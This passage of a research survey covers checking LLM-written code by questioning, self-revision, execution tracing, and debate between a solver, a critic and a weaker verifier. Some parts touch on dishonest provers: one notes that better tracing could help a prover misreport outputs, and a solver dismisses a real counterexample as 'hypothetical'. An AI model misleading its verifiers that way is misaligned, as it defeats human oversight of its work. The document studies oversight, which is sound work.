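Someone who doesn't know which programs are faulty has to question the correct ones too. After GPT-3.5-turbo answered the targeted questions about the 54 correct programs, an average of 6.2 of them (about 12%, according to the paper) no longer passed their tests. Only 0.4 of these had one of the targeted errors, while 2 gave wrong output and 3.8 crashed in other ways.

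The researchers noticed that the general request led GPT-3.5-turbo to change faulty programs drastically and sometimes replace them entirely. But they didn't try that request on the correct programs, so it is unclear whether targeted questions do less damage.

Breaking 12% of correct programs can outweigh the benefit of the questions. Suppose that 50 out of 100 programs are correct. In *Bugs in Large Language Models Generated Code*, 9.6% of the faulty programs had a hallucinated object and 8.6% had a wrong attribute, so about 9 of the other 50 programs would have one of the targeted bugs. If the questions got 42% of those running, and all of these then gave the right output, they would rescue about 4 programs and break about 6 correct ones. This is a rough estimate, because the 54 correct programs came from tasks on which these bugs had occurred, and the questions might also help with other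 bugs.

Unguided revision has the same problem in newer work. *Reassessing One-Round Test-Time Refinement for Code Generation* (2026) had seven models revise programs from three collections without running them. This lowered the share of correct programs in 16 of the 21 combinations of model and collection, by up to 8 percentage points. In *One Step Forward, Two Steps Back*, critics reported nonexistent flaws in correct programs, and the revising model then introduced real bugs. The problem was worse with smaller critics.

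Models may also accept the suggestion that something is wrong. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents by falsely blaming their correct work for later problems, in tasks where the agents had no way to check the accusation. The worst-affected model damaged the work in 60% of runs.

Changing only the programs that a model has rejected limits the damage. In Farrag's study, models proposed 406 fixes for programs labeled correct, and 17.5% of these fixes failed the tests or did not run. That figure can't be compared directly with the 12%, because it leaves out the correct programs that the models accepted. Applying every fix would have broken a correct program in about 2.8% of all reviews of correct programs. After excluding programs that had been labeled correct but turned out to be defective, 28.9% of the fixes broke the program, which happened in only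 1.7% of the reviews. When the models rejected buggy programs, 93.1% of their fixes passed the tests. Farrag's models were much newer than GPT-3.5-turbo, which may explain most of the difference from the 12%.

### Letting software answer the question

In Kouemo Ngassom and Tambon's method, a fixed procedure picks out the suspicious calls, but a model decides which of them are faulty. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) suggests that it matters whether a model or a fixed procedure makes this decision. The study used formal specifications, which describe a problem in a language that a computer can process. Repairs broke 11.8% of the specifications that had been correct when a model diagnosed the faults, compared with 1.3% when a fixed procedure did.

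*Static analyzers* such as Pyright already look for invalid attribute calls. They work out what kind of value each variable can hold, without running the program, and report calls that the value does not support. Kouemo Ngassom and Tambon argue that such tools may miss attribute errors in Python.

*An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* (Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues, 2026) compared Pyright with OpenAI's o3-mini on programs that use Python libraries. The table shows the results, in percent, for programs written by GPT-4. Recall and precision here refer to flagging faulty programs.

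| Collection | Pyright: recall | Pyright: precision | o3-mini: recall | o3-mini: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DS-1000 | 62 | 50 | 43 | 55 |
| ODEX | 82 | 43 | 32 | 79 |
| BigCodeBench | 20 | 34 | 11 | 57 |

Pyright found more of the faulty programs than o3-mini but also raised more false alarms. The researchers asked o3-mini only whether the code would run, so it might have done better with a list of specific calls to check. A model could also check only the calls that Pyright reports.

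### Questions about correctness and edge cases

Taherkhani, DaghighFarsoodeh and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Meets Verification*, asked about more than two types of bug. They adapted *chain-of-verification*, a method for catching factual errors in which a model drafts an answer, writes questions to check it, answers them and revises the draft. For code, the model writes questions about five subjects:

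- whether the program gives the correct output for valid inputs
- whether its reasoning is sound and complete
- how it handles edge cases
- whether it respects every constraint in the task description
- how robust it is to invalid or unexpected inputs

The subjects of the questions are fixed, but the model chooses the questions themselves and answers them by reasoning about what the program does. If it finds no problems, it keeps the draft. Otherwise it writes a new version using the task, the draft, the questions and the answers, then checks that version the same way. As in plain review, questions about robustness can lead the model to require behavior that the specification doesn't.

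The researchers wanted to generate reliable tests when no correct program exists yet. They had a model write a set of tests and, separately, several programs that went through the questioning. They then ran every program on every test and grouped the programs that passed exactly the same tests. They scored each group by multiplying the number of tests passed by the square root of the number of programs in the group. A group of four programs that pass the same 9 tests scores 18, for example, while a single program that passes 12 tests scores 12. The researchers used a program from the highest-scoring group in place of the missing correct solution and kept only the tests that it passed.

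To measure the effect of questioning, they repeated the procedure with first drafts in place of the questioned programs. Each cell in the table gives the percentage with questioning, then without it. Recall here is the share of valid tests that the procedure kept, and precision is the share of kept tests that were valid. Line coverage is the share of a program's lines that the tests run, and the *mutation score* is the share of small, deliberate changes to a program that the tests detect.

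| Collection | Model | Recall | Precision | Line coverage | Mutation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench-Hard | Qwen3-Coder | 91 / 85 | 91 / 91 | 87 / 82 | 67 / 61 |
| BigCodeBench-Hard | Gemma 3 | 90 / 88 | 90 / 90 | 81 / 77 | 72 / 68 |
| BigCodeBench-Hard | GPT-5 mini | 95 / 93 | 86 / 83 | 87 / 84 | 61 / 58 |
| LBPP | Qwen3-Coder | 93 / 81 | 88 / 89 | 93 / 86 | 85 / 79 |
| LBPP | Gemma 3 | 89 / 85 | 84 / 84 | 74 / 71 | 55 / 49 |
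| LBPP | GPT-5 mini | 96 / 93 | 84 / 84 | 91 / 89 | 65 / 62 |

Questioning mainly kept the procedure from discarding valid tests. Recall was lower without questioning, which the researchers attribute to less accurate stand-in programs, because a faulty program fails some valid tests. Precision hardly changed in five of the six cases, so questioning did little to remove invalid tests. The procedure as a whole had a much larger effect, raising the share of valid tests by 7 to 39 percentage points.

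It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the questions themselves, because the researchers compared the revised code with unrevised first drafts. They did not test revision after a general request, a comparison that Kouemo Ngassom and Tambon included. They also don't report how many correct drafts became incorrect after the questioning.

### When the solver has misread the task

The most common bug in *Bugs in Large Language Models Generated Code* was a misinterpretation of the task, which affected 20.8% of the faulty programs. One task was to convert a number to text using a given alphabet as the digits. With the alphabet "01", for example, the number 5 should become "101". PanGu-Coder wrote:

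```python
def int_to_string(number: int, alphabet: str) -> str:
    return alphabet[number]
```

This function only looks up the character at position `number`. It correctly turns 1 into "1", but it crashes on 5 because the alphabet has only two characters.

The function contains no attribute calls and no undefined functions, so the two templates would produce no questions about it. A third template could generate questions about whether each position exists in the text. Those questions would point to the faulty line, but the obvious repair would be to check that `number` is not too large, which would stop the crash but leave the function unable to convert any number correctly.

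Chain-of-verification could do better, because the model has the task description when it writes its questions. Asking what the function should return for 5 and "01" would expose the error if the model answered correctly. But a model that misread the task while writing the program may misread it again while answering. Comparing several programs may not help either, since Taherkhani and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure can fail when wrong programs and tests agree.

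Misreadings of the specification were also common in the tests. Of 100 invalid tests that Taherkhani and colleagues examined, 28 required behavior the specification did not ask for and 15 were based on a misunderstanding of its logic. Another 19 used a wrong function or call, the kind of error that a template can target.

How much a template can catch depends on the type of code. *Beyond Synthetic Benchmarks* (2025) analyzed the errors of seven models, including GPT-5. On code from real projects, attribute errors made up 46% to 49% of test failures and undefined names less than 0.3%. On an artificial benchmark, 2% of failures were attribute errors, 14% were undefined names, and 72% were wrong results. *CodeTD* (2026) estimates that about 78% of incorrect programs by modern coding models have logical errors, meaning they do not do what the prompt asked.

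Questions about attributes could therefore still help with project code, though perhaps less than the 46% to 49% suggests. In some of those failures, a test may have looked for an attribute that the new code lacked, and questions about the program's own calls would not reveal that.

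## How well models answer questions about programs that models wrote

Questions generated from a program's structure are more useful when the generator also produces the correct answers. Programming teachers use such a tool to check whether students understand the code they have just written. *Let's Ask AI About Their Programs* (Lehtinen, Koutcheme and Hellas, 2024) tests language models with it.

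GPT-3.5 wrote ten programs for each of six introductory exercises, such as finding the longest word in a text or averaging the positive numbers in a list. The researchers kept only the programs that passed the exercise's automated tests. A tool then filled in as many of its eight question templates as fitted each program, producing 399 multiple-choice questions. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both answered all of them, so GPT-3.5 was answering questions about its own code and GPT-4 about another model's.

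| Question | Number asked | GPT-3.5 correct | GPT-4 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of these are parameter names? | 60 | 95% | 100% |
| Which of these are variable names? | 60 | 73% | 98% |
| Which is the last line of the loop? | 50 | 40% | 72% |
| On which line does the program create this variable? | 60 | 63% | 93% |
| What role does this variable play? | 47 | 83% | 91% |
| What is the purpose of this line? | 16 | 88% | 100% |
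| How many times does the loop run on this input? | 50 | 68% | 86% |
| Which values does this variable take on this input, in order? | 56 | 55% | 70% |
| All questions | 399 | 69% | 88% |

The last two types matter most for finding bugs, because they are about what happens on a particular input. GPT-4 got 70% of the variable traces right. It did worst on one of the simplest exercises, adding up the odd numbers among three integers, where it got only 20% right. Students in earlier studies answered 30% to 50% of similar tracing questions correctly, but the programs were different.

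The researchers also looked for the first mistake in each wrong answer's explanation. GPT-3.5 most often described a step that the program didn't take (31 answers) or miscounted lines (30). GPT-4 most often chose a wrong option and then made a false claim to justify it (14 of its 47 wrong answers). In one case, the loop ended on line 7 but GPT-4 answered line 6. Its explanation correctly placed line 7 inside the loop, then repeated the wrong answer. The prompt had asked the models to "answer and explain", and a small informal check suggested that explaining each option before answering would help.

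Some errors had no bearing on whether the program worked. One question asked for the values of a variable that held a position in a list. The variable started at 0, and the first pass through the loop set it to 0 again. GPT-4 left out the second 0 and traced everything else correctly. The omission made no difference to the program's output. This invented function does the same thing:

```python
def position_of_longest(words):
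    best = 0
    length = 0
    for i in range(len(words)):
        if len(words[i]) > length:
            length = len(words[i])
            best = i
    return best
```

For the list ["cat", "horse"], `best` takes the values 0, 0 and 1. A prover that answers "0, then 1" has made a mistake, but its result is right and the function is correct.

### What a wrong answer says about the program

All 60 programs had passed their tests, so every wrong answer the models gave was about a working program. A verifier that rejected a program whenever the prover made a mistake would have rejected many of these programs. The tool averaged between six and seven questions per program, so if GPT-4's errors were independent, it would have answered every question correctly for only about 43% of the programs.

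A wrong answer is evidence of a bug only if provers make more mistakes about faulty programs than about correct ones. Lehtinen and colleagues had no faulty programs to compare. Bayes' rule shows how much the difference matters:

odds of a bug after a wrong answer = odds before × (rate of wrong answers on faulty programs ÷ rate on correct programs)

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 programs are faulty, and the verifier asks the prover one question about each, already knowing the right answer. The prover answers wrongly for 20% of the correct programs and 40% of the faulty ones. These numbers are invented.

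| | Correct programs | Faulty programs | Share faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the question | 800 | 200 | 20% |
| After a wrong answer | 160 | 80 | 33% |
| After a right answer | 640 | 120 | 16% |

A wrong answer doubles the odds of a bug from 1:4 to 1:2, but two thirds of the programs with wrong answers are still correct. A better prover might answer wrongly for only 2% of the correct programs and 20% of the faulty ones. Out of 1,000 programs, 56 would then have wrong answers, and 40 of those (71%) would be faulty. If the prover answered wrongly for 2% of both groups, a wrong answer would not change the odds of a bug.

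A true answer can be much stronger evidence. If the prover correctly says that `largest_product` returns 0 for [0, 5, 0], that one answer proves the program wrong. The verifier therefore learns more by comparing true answers with the specification than by counting the prover's mistakes.

Some evidence suggests that models make more mistakes about faulty programs than about correct ones. In *The Counterfeit Conundrum*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2024) collected wrong programs that models had written and that had passed weak checks, such as a tenth of the tests. They gave models a program and an input, without the task description, and asked for the output. The models did much worse on inputs where the program failed than on correct programs. They often gave the output that a correct program would have produced, and some did this more often than they gave the actual output. GPT-4 made this mistake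 less often. The models did no worse on their own programs than on other models' programs.

In the Bayes example, a higher error rate on faulty programs makes a wrong answer more informative, but only to a verifier that knows the answer is wrong. An answer that describes what a correct program would do, like the false trace of [0, 5, 0] in the first section, could mislead a verifier that doesn't know it is wrong.

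### Training models on execution traces

Models usually learn from code without any record of what happens when it runs. In *What I Cannot Execute, I Do Not Understand*, Armengol-Estapé, Carbonneaux and colleagues (2025) recorded more than 1.5 million runs of about 300,000 Python functions and trained Llama 3.1 8B on the traces. They tested how well it could predict the outputs of functions in CruxEval, a collection of 800 generated Python functions of 3 to 13 lines.

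Before this training, the model got 37.8% of the outputs right. Training it to predict the output directly raised this to 49.3%, and training it to write a trace of which variables changed after each line raised it to 79.7%. Both the trace and the output were correct in 76.6% of cases, so about 3% of the outputs were right despite an error in the trace.

Small errors add up over a trace. One version of the model predicted a single line at a time and got 96.3% of these steps completely right. Its traces averaged 8.3 lines, and 0.963<sup>8.3</sup> is 73%, almost exactly the share of whole functions it got right. At the same error rate, it would get only about 2% of 100-line traces right. Some long runs are easier than this suggests because their steps are repetitive. On simple algorithms, models trained this way correctly traced runs of up to 14,000 steps.

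Training a model to predict outputs doesn't necessarily teach it to trace a program's execution. *ExecVerify* (2026) describes models trained only on inputs and outputs that invented steps which a condition in the code should have made them skip. A model that was also rewarded for correct intermediate steps left those steps out.

Better tracing also doesn't necessarily make a model better at software work. *CWM* (2025) introduces Meta's Code World Model, which Meta trained on large numbers of Python traces. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) cites a comparison from that project in which adding traces raised a smaller model's CruxEval score from 44.6% to 73.9%. The smaller model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing issues in real software projects, went from 18.6% to 18.4%.

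### Accuracy in 2026

*Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs*, from October 2026, gives some of the most recent figures. It tested models on 371 Python and C++ programs, mostly solutions to programming contest problems. The models could not run code. For each program, they predicted the output for one input that produces a short run and another that produces a longer one. They also predicted the values of several variables at two points in the longer run, partway through a loop and just after it. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

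| Model | Output, short run | Output, long run | Values inside the loop | Values after the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.0 | 77.0 | 65.5 | 63.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 91.5 | 71.0 | 52.8 | 39.8 |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.2 | 64.5 | 36.2 | 33.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 82.0 | 44.2 | 16.5 | 14.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, minimal reasoning | 46.2 | 32.9 | 7.8 | 12.6 |

The first four rows are for models set to reason at length before answering. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol got only half as many short-run outputs right, so a prover that has to answer immediately is a poor source of traces.

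In one case, the shorter input made the program's loop run 5 times and the longer one made it run 1,002 times. A verifier can often avoid such long runs by asking about the smallest input that would reveal the suspected bug, such as [0, 5, 0]. But some code was too hard even with the shorter inputs. On a routine from NetworkX, a Python library for analyzing networks, GPT-5.6 Sol got 6 of 120 answers right, and the other models got none.

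Writing out a full trace is harder still. *CodeAlchemy* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 reproduced only 5.6% of a set of traces exactly, though the researchers had chosen them for their difficulty.

Edge cases also make answers less reliable. *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces* (Abdollahi, Tasnia and colleagues, 2025) tested how well four reasoning models predicted the outputs of reference solutions to 427 programming problems. The predictions were wrong 5.9% of the time on ordinary inputs and 10.8% of the time on edge cases, which included empty, single-element and very large inputs. The most common errors were in computation, such as arithmetic or counting the items in a list. Giving the models a tool for these steps corrected 58% of the computation errors.

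### Answers that follow expectations

Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models follow the rules of a programming language or their expectations of what code does in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, first released in October 2025. They gave models a small C-like language and a formal statement of its rules. In one version, they swapped the meanings of familiar operators, so that "+" meant subtraction. In another, they replaced the operators with symbols from a rarely used script. The table shows how often, in percent, models correctly predicted the final values of the variables in programs that people had written.

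| Model | Usual meanings | Swapped meanings | Unfamiliar symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ 32B | 98 | 7 | 86 |
| o3-mini | 100 | 63 | 95 |
| GPT-5-mini | 100 | 79 | 99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99 | 98 | 100 |

Most models could apply new rules to new symbols but had trouble when a symbol already had a familiar meaning. These rows use one of the study's two ways of wording the rules. With the other wording, QwQ did better on the swapped operators (71%) and o3-mini did worse (41%). The researchers also asked for a complete trace listing every rule applied at every step, which is more detail than a verifier would usually need. Only four of the eleven models ever got one right, and the best result was 35%.

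*Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues, 2026) found that open coding models also relied on expectations when judging whether a program was valid under the given rules.

A bug can create a similar conflict, because a faulty loop often looks like a familiar correct one. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (Spiess, Devanbu and Barr, 2026) tested models on ten altered inputs for each of 684 CruxEval functions. GPT-5.2 predicted the output correctly for 99% of the original inputs but only 80% of the altered ones, and it got all the altered inputs right for 56% of the functions. Its score on the original inputs also fell to 76% when the researchers changed the prompt, so its 99% may partly reflect familiarity with the benchmark. Gemini 3 Pro scored 99% on both the original and altered inputs, and it got all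 the altered inputs right for 97% of the functions. Its results show that a strong model can avoid being misled by familiar-looking code, but scores on a standard test may not reveal which models are misled.

The wording of a question can also suggest an answer. The standard CruxEval prompt asks for a function's output and doesn't mention that the function might crash. When an input did cause a crash, GPT-5.2 predicted the right error 15% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 49%. Adding an instruction and an example about errors raised these figures to 81% and 98%. A verifier should therefore ask what happens when the program runs on an input, not just what it returns.

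Mentioning errors in the prompt can make a model predict crashes that don't happen, though. With a prompt that mentioned errors and told the model to track each value's type, GPT-5.2's accuracy on inputs where the program ran normally fell from 81% to 76%, partly for this reason. Gemini's accuracy did not change.

### Models that simulate their own programs

Maimon, Yoran and colleagues (April 2026) reported in *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* that a model can learn to trace its own programs well enough to improve them. They trained models on step-by-step descriptions of real runs, written in ordinary language, then rewarded them for predicting outputs correctly. Before this training, their main model, a version of Meta's Code World Model, correctly predicted the outputs of its own contest solutions 58% of the time on one set of problems and 69% on another. After this training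 and further training on solving problems, it got 80% and 87% right.

Contest problems come with a few public tests, each giving an input and the expected output. The researchers used these to have the model question itself:

1. The model writes a program.
2. It predicts the program's output for each public test, without seeing the problem or the expected output.
3. It compares its predictions with the expected outputs, then submits the program or writes a new version.
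4. It can repeat the second and third steps up to nine times.

The model acts first as solver, then as prover, then as verifier. Hiding the expected output in the second step stops the model from repeating it, but Gu and colleagues' models often gave the output a correct program would give even without seeing the task.

The table shows the percentage of problems the model solved on each set, as judged by hidden tests.

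| Method | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to solve problems, no simulation | 60.8 | 61.0 |
| Simulating its own programs | 63.2 | 62.3 |
| Same procedure with real execution | 65.3 | 63.8 |

Simulation achieved about half the improvement of real execution. On the first set, revision turned 10.4% of all solutions from wrong to right and 5.0% from right to wrong. A model that revises programs based on its own predictions can still break correct ones, as GPT-3.5-turbo did in Kouemo Ngassom and Tambon's experiment, but here revision fixed more programs than it broke.

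### Whether better tracing makes questioning stronger or unnecessary

Maimon and colleagues also tried the same procedure on models without the extra training. Qwen3-32B's solve rate was 10.6 percentage points lower than in a single attempt on the first set of problems, and 20.1 points lower on the second. The original Code World Model also did worse. After a manual check, the researchers concluded that the models struggled to predict outputs and ignored the feedback. The same questions therefore helped or hurt depending on how well the model could answer them. This is the best evidence here that better tracing makes questioning more effective.

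But a verifier that can trace a program itself needs a prover less. In another experiment, the trained model correctly predicted 86% of the outputs of programs written by Qwen3-32B. It then chose among several of Qwen's solutions to each problem almost as successfully as if it had run them. Qwen never answered questions about its code, so it had no chance to mislead the verifier or give the kind of vague reassurance that Hammond and Adam-Day's provers gave.

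This works only if the verifier is good at tracing. A weaker verifier still depends on the prover's answers. Better tracing by the prover doesn't make it honest, and could even help a dishonest prover identify exactly which outputs to misreport. None of these tracing studies tested a prover trying to mislead. When the program is easy to run, running it gives the output without these tracing errors.

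Neither tracing nor execution determines which inputs to try. Even with real execution, 86.1% of the final programs on Maimon and colleagues' first set passed the public tests, but only 65.3% solved the problem. Some of the programs that passed only the public tests may have been too slow, which the hidden tests also check. The rest gave wrong results on inputs that the public tests did not include, so even a perfect trace of every public test would not have exposed their errors.

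## Questioning the solver compared with hearing an independent critic

In Hammond and Adam-Day's code experiment, the prover defended human-written programs, some of which another model had sabotaged. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had the solver defend its own program, so the bugs were mistakes it had made while trying to solve the problem. As an alternative to hearing from the solver, they also tested a *critic*, which examined the program separately and told the verifier whether it agreed that the program was correct.

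In the main experiments, the solver argued for its program and the verifier read the argument without asking questions, so the experiments covered only part of what happens in cross-examination.

### What the verifier could see

The programs were solutions to 976 problems from CodeContests+, a collection of programming contest problems with improved tests. The researchers also used 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver must work out the rule behind a few pairs of colored grids and apply it to a new grid. They tested five pairings, each with a stronger model as solver and critic and a weaker one from the same family as verifier. The critic was another copy of the solver's model, so it was independent only in that it had not written the answer.

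The verifier judged each answer from one of four sets of material:

- the answer alone
- the answer and the solver's defense of it
- the answer and the critic's opening assessment
- the answer, the critic's assessment, and two rounds of speeches from both sides (full debate)

The second set-up is a form of *consultancy*, in which one model argues for an answer with no opponent. The researchers call it "open" because the solver chose the answer it defends, whereas in some older studies it was assigned one.

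They scored the verdicts by *macro-F1*, the average of two F1 scores, one for identifying right answers and one for wrong ones. Suppose 74 of 100 programs are correct, about the share for the best solver on code. A verifier that accepts every program is right 74% of the time. Its F1 is 85% for correct programs but zero for wrong ones, so its macro-F1 is only 43%.

The table gives macro-F1 in percent, from the team's June 2026 update to *When does debate help a weak judge?*

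| Task | Solver and critic | Verifier | Answer only | Answer and defense | Answer and critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 66.1 | 69.2 | 84.6 | 83.3 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 78.9 | 77.7 | 77.3 | 79.1 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 72.9 | 74.1 | 75.2 | 73.9 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 71.9 | 76.6 | 89.6 | 90.6 |
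| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1 | 61.5 | 76.1 | 77.3 |

The paper mainly compares full debate with the solver's defense. On code, debate scored 14.0 points higher with the larger Qwen pair. It made no measurable difference with the other two pairs, although the experiment could have missed effects smaller than about 3 to 5 points. On the puzzles, debate scored 14.0 and 15.7 points higher.

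With the larger Qwen pair, the critic helped mostly by reducing false acceptances. The paper's error counts imply that the verifier accepted about 65% of the wrong programs when it saw only the program, 61% after the solver's defense and 30% after the critique. It rejected about 5% or 6% of the correct programs in each case.

A commenter on the post objected that macro-F1 favors verifiers that accept and reject in more equal numbers. The researchers replied with accuracy figures, which showed the same pattern on code. Debate was 7.6 points more accurate than the solver's defense with the larger Qwen pair, and the differences with the other two pairs were small enough to be due to chance.

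### How much of the gain needs a critic

Part of the 14-point gain depended on the verifier's instructions. Under the original prompt, the verifier had to distrust the solver's defense, trace an example itself, and name a failing input before rejecting a program. When the researchers removed these instructions, along with one to accept programs when in doubt, the larger Qwen pair scored about 8 points higher without a critic. Its scores with a critic hardly changed, so debate's advantage over the solver's defense fell to 7.3 points.

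A stronger verifier reduced the advantage further. When Qwen3.5-122B itself was the verifier and saw only the program, macro-F1 was 80.1%. Switching to it achieved about three quarters of the improvement that the critique had brought to the smaller verifier. With the larger verifier, debate's advantage over the solver's defense was 3.3 points, or a statistically insignificant 1.9 with the simpler prompt. If the larger model is available as a critic, it is therefore also worth considering as the verifier.

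Adding a second solver did not make up for the lack of a critic. The researchers tested both Qwen pairs with two solvers, each of which wrote and defended its own program. The larger pair's verifier did no better than with one solver, and the smaller pair's did worse.

### What the solver's defense changed

Elasky and colleagues conclude that a solver's defense makes the verifier more likely to agree with it, whether or not the solver is right. On the puzzles, Claude Opus 4.5 rejected about 35% of the right answers and accepted about 41% of the wrong ones when it saw only the answer (again calculated from the error counts). After the solver's defense, it rejected 4% of the right answers but accepted 70% of the wrong ones. Its macro-F1 stayed about the same because the two changes offset each other.

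The evidence for this conclusion is weaker on code. With the smallest verifier, Qwen3-4B, the defense changed 126 verdicts from rejection to acceptance and 70 from acceptance to rejection. With the other two pairs, the changes nearly canceled out (58 and 57 for the larger Qwen pair, 41 and 47 for gpt-oss).

The June update added competition mathematics, where the solver's defense seems to have done more harm. All three verifiers scored lower with the defense than with the answer alone:

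| Solver and verifier | Answer only | Answer and defense | Answer and critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 64.1 | 53.5 | 70.9 | 69.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | 75.0 | 68.2 | 72.7 | 74.6 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 62.5 | 54.1 | 62.5 | 57.5 |

Whether debate looks helpful for the gpt-oss pair depends on the baseline. The verifier did better with debate than with the solver's defense, but it did just as well with no arguments.

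Hammond and Adam-Day's verifier, by contrast, did better when it received messages from a prover, possibly because it had been rejecting too many correct programs. Qwen3.5-35B already accepted most of the wrong programs before it received any defense of them, so more arguments for acceptance could do little to correct that.

### When a critic helps

According to Elasky and colleagues, a critic helps only if it is better than the verifier at telling right answers from wrong ones, and if the verifier checks what the critic says instead of just summarizing it.

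The first condition fits all five pairings. The table compares the macro-F1 of the critic's own verdicts, calculated from the paper's counts, with the verifier's macro-F1 when it saw only the answer.

| Task | Pair | Critic | Verifier alone | Did the critic help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Larger Qwen | 86 | 66 | Yes |
| Code | gpt-oss | 73 | 79 | No |
| Code | Smaller Qwen | 74 | 73 | No |
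| Puzzles | Gemini | 90 | 72 | Yes |
| Puzzles | Claude | 74 | 62 | Yes |

A more obvious predictor, whether the stronger model is better at judging answers than at producing them, failed because this was true in every pairing, including the two where the stronger model did not help as a critic.

For the second condition, the researchers had Claude Opus read transcripts and note whether the verifier had done any checking of its own, such as tracing the program. When gpt-oss-20B reached a correct verdict, it had done its own checking 82% of the time after the solver's defense, 31% in full debate and 16% after the critique alone. The rate for Qwen3-4B also fell, from 67% after the defense to 53% in full debate and 25% after the critique alone. The three verifiers that benefited from a critic did their own checking at least 78% of the time in every setup.

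The evidence for this condition is less direct. Nobody checked Claude's labels by hand. The two conditions also held or failed together in all five pairings, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of checking. A verifier could gain from a better critic by copying its verdicts. The larger Qwen verifier's recall was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when it was wrong. Harder problems may account for some of the drop, but the researchers conclude in their post that the verifier was probably "just rubber stamping".

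### Two disputed programs

The paper prints full transcripts for two of the programs, and both are less tidy than its summaries of them.

In the first example, the task was to block as few grid points as possible so that no path of single steps up, down, left or right leads out of a circle of radius n. The program by gpt-oss-120B rounds n up to a power of two and multiplies by 4. This is wrong, and the critic rejected the program, but only because it had misread the code. It claimed that the program multiplies n itself by 4, and so prints 12 for n = 3 and 0 for n = 0. The program actually prints 16 and 1, both correct. The verifier identified the misreading and wrongly accepted the program.

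The verifier had also tried n = 10, for which the program prints 64. It listed 64 as the expected answer too, apparently using the program's own formula, and so missed that this case is a counterexample. Blocking 56 points is enough, because every path out has to pass through one of the 56 points in the circle that have a neighbor outside it.

The verifier's mistake here was to treat the failure of the critic's objections as evidence that the program was correct. Elasky and colleagues instead say that the verifier ignored a valid objection about n = 0. They describe the program as having no special case for that input, but the printed program has one.

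In the other transcript, the program had to build a tree of n points whose subtree sizes add up to s, or print "No" if none exists. With three points, the smallest possible total is 5, because the root's subtree contains all three points and each of the others contains at least one. Qwen3.5-122B's program prints "No" for a small s only if s is less than n, so for n = 3 and s = 3 it wrongly prints "Yes" and a tree whose total is 5.

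The paper counts this as a success for the critic, but the critic's official verdict was that the program was correct. In reasoning that seems to have leaked into its speech, the critic worked out that the program fails for n = 2 and s = 2. It kept defending the program because its instructions did not allow it to change position. The solver dismissed the case as one of several "hypothetical boundary inputs". The verifier traced the program on n = 3 and s = 3 and rejected it.

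So the decisive input did come up in the exchange, but neither the solver nor the critic used it as an argument against the program. The verifier could have tested the same fault by asking the solver what the program prints for n = 2 and s = 2, if it had come up with that input.

### Rebuttals

In full debate, the solver and critic could respond to each other's arguments, which is the closest the main experiment came to follow-up questions. These rebuttals made no measurable difference to macro-F1 in the three pairings where the critic helped. The verifiers in those pairings gave the same verdict with and without the rebuttals in 94% to 99% of cases.

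On code, rebuttals changed 104 of the Qwen3-4B verifier's verdicts from rejection to acceptance and 28 from acceptance to rejection. The verifier rejected fewer correct programs but accepted more wrong ones, and its overall error rate barely changed.

The rules of the debate may have made the rebuttals less effective. In each round, the solver and critic wrote their speeches at the same time, and neither could change its position. In one debate about a correct program, the critic left a line out of its trace and wrongly concluded that the program fails. The solver pointed out the missing line, but the critic repeated the same trace. A verifier allowed to ask questions could have asked the critic what that line does.

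Leaving out the rebuttals also saves money. For the larger Qwen pair, reviewing an existing program cost an estimated 1.6 cents without any arguments, 2.1 cents with the critique, 3.5 cents with the solver's defense and 5.9 cents with full debate. The critique was also more useful than the defense on these problems.

### Earlier results on debate and consultancy

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reported a clearer benefit from debate. People without expert knowledge judged answers correctly 88% of the time after debates between the most persuasive models, compared with 78% after consultancy and 60% with no help. For model verifiers, the figures were 76%, 54% and 48%. But the verifiers could not read the text the questions were about, so the debaters' quotations gave them information they lacked. A verifier reviewing code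 can usually see the whole program.

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) compared debate with consultancy on nine sets of questions, and debate did better on every set. The researchers caution that consultancy was an easy baseline to beat, because they assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time. On the sets where the verifier had the same information as the debaters, debate had little or no advantage over letting the verifier answer alone.

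Early work on code was less promising. Researchers at New York University ran two pilots in which people who could not program judged models' arguments about what a function returns. According to *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem*, they dropped the project mainly because GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus did not argue well enough for wrong answers to easy questions.

In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako reported mostly negative results with smaller models. Debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 comparisons on code and puzzles, and showing the verifier only the answers worked at least as well as either in nearly every case. In one code experiment, two solvers each defended their own program. When both programs were wrong, the verifier was right 11% of the time after debate and 62% after consultancy.

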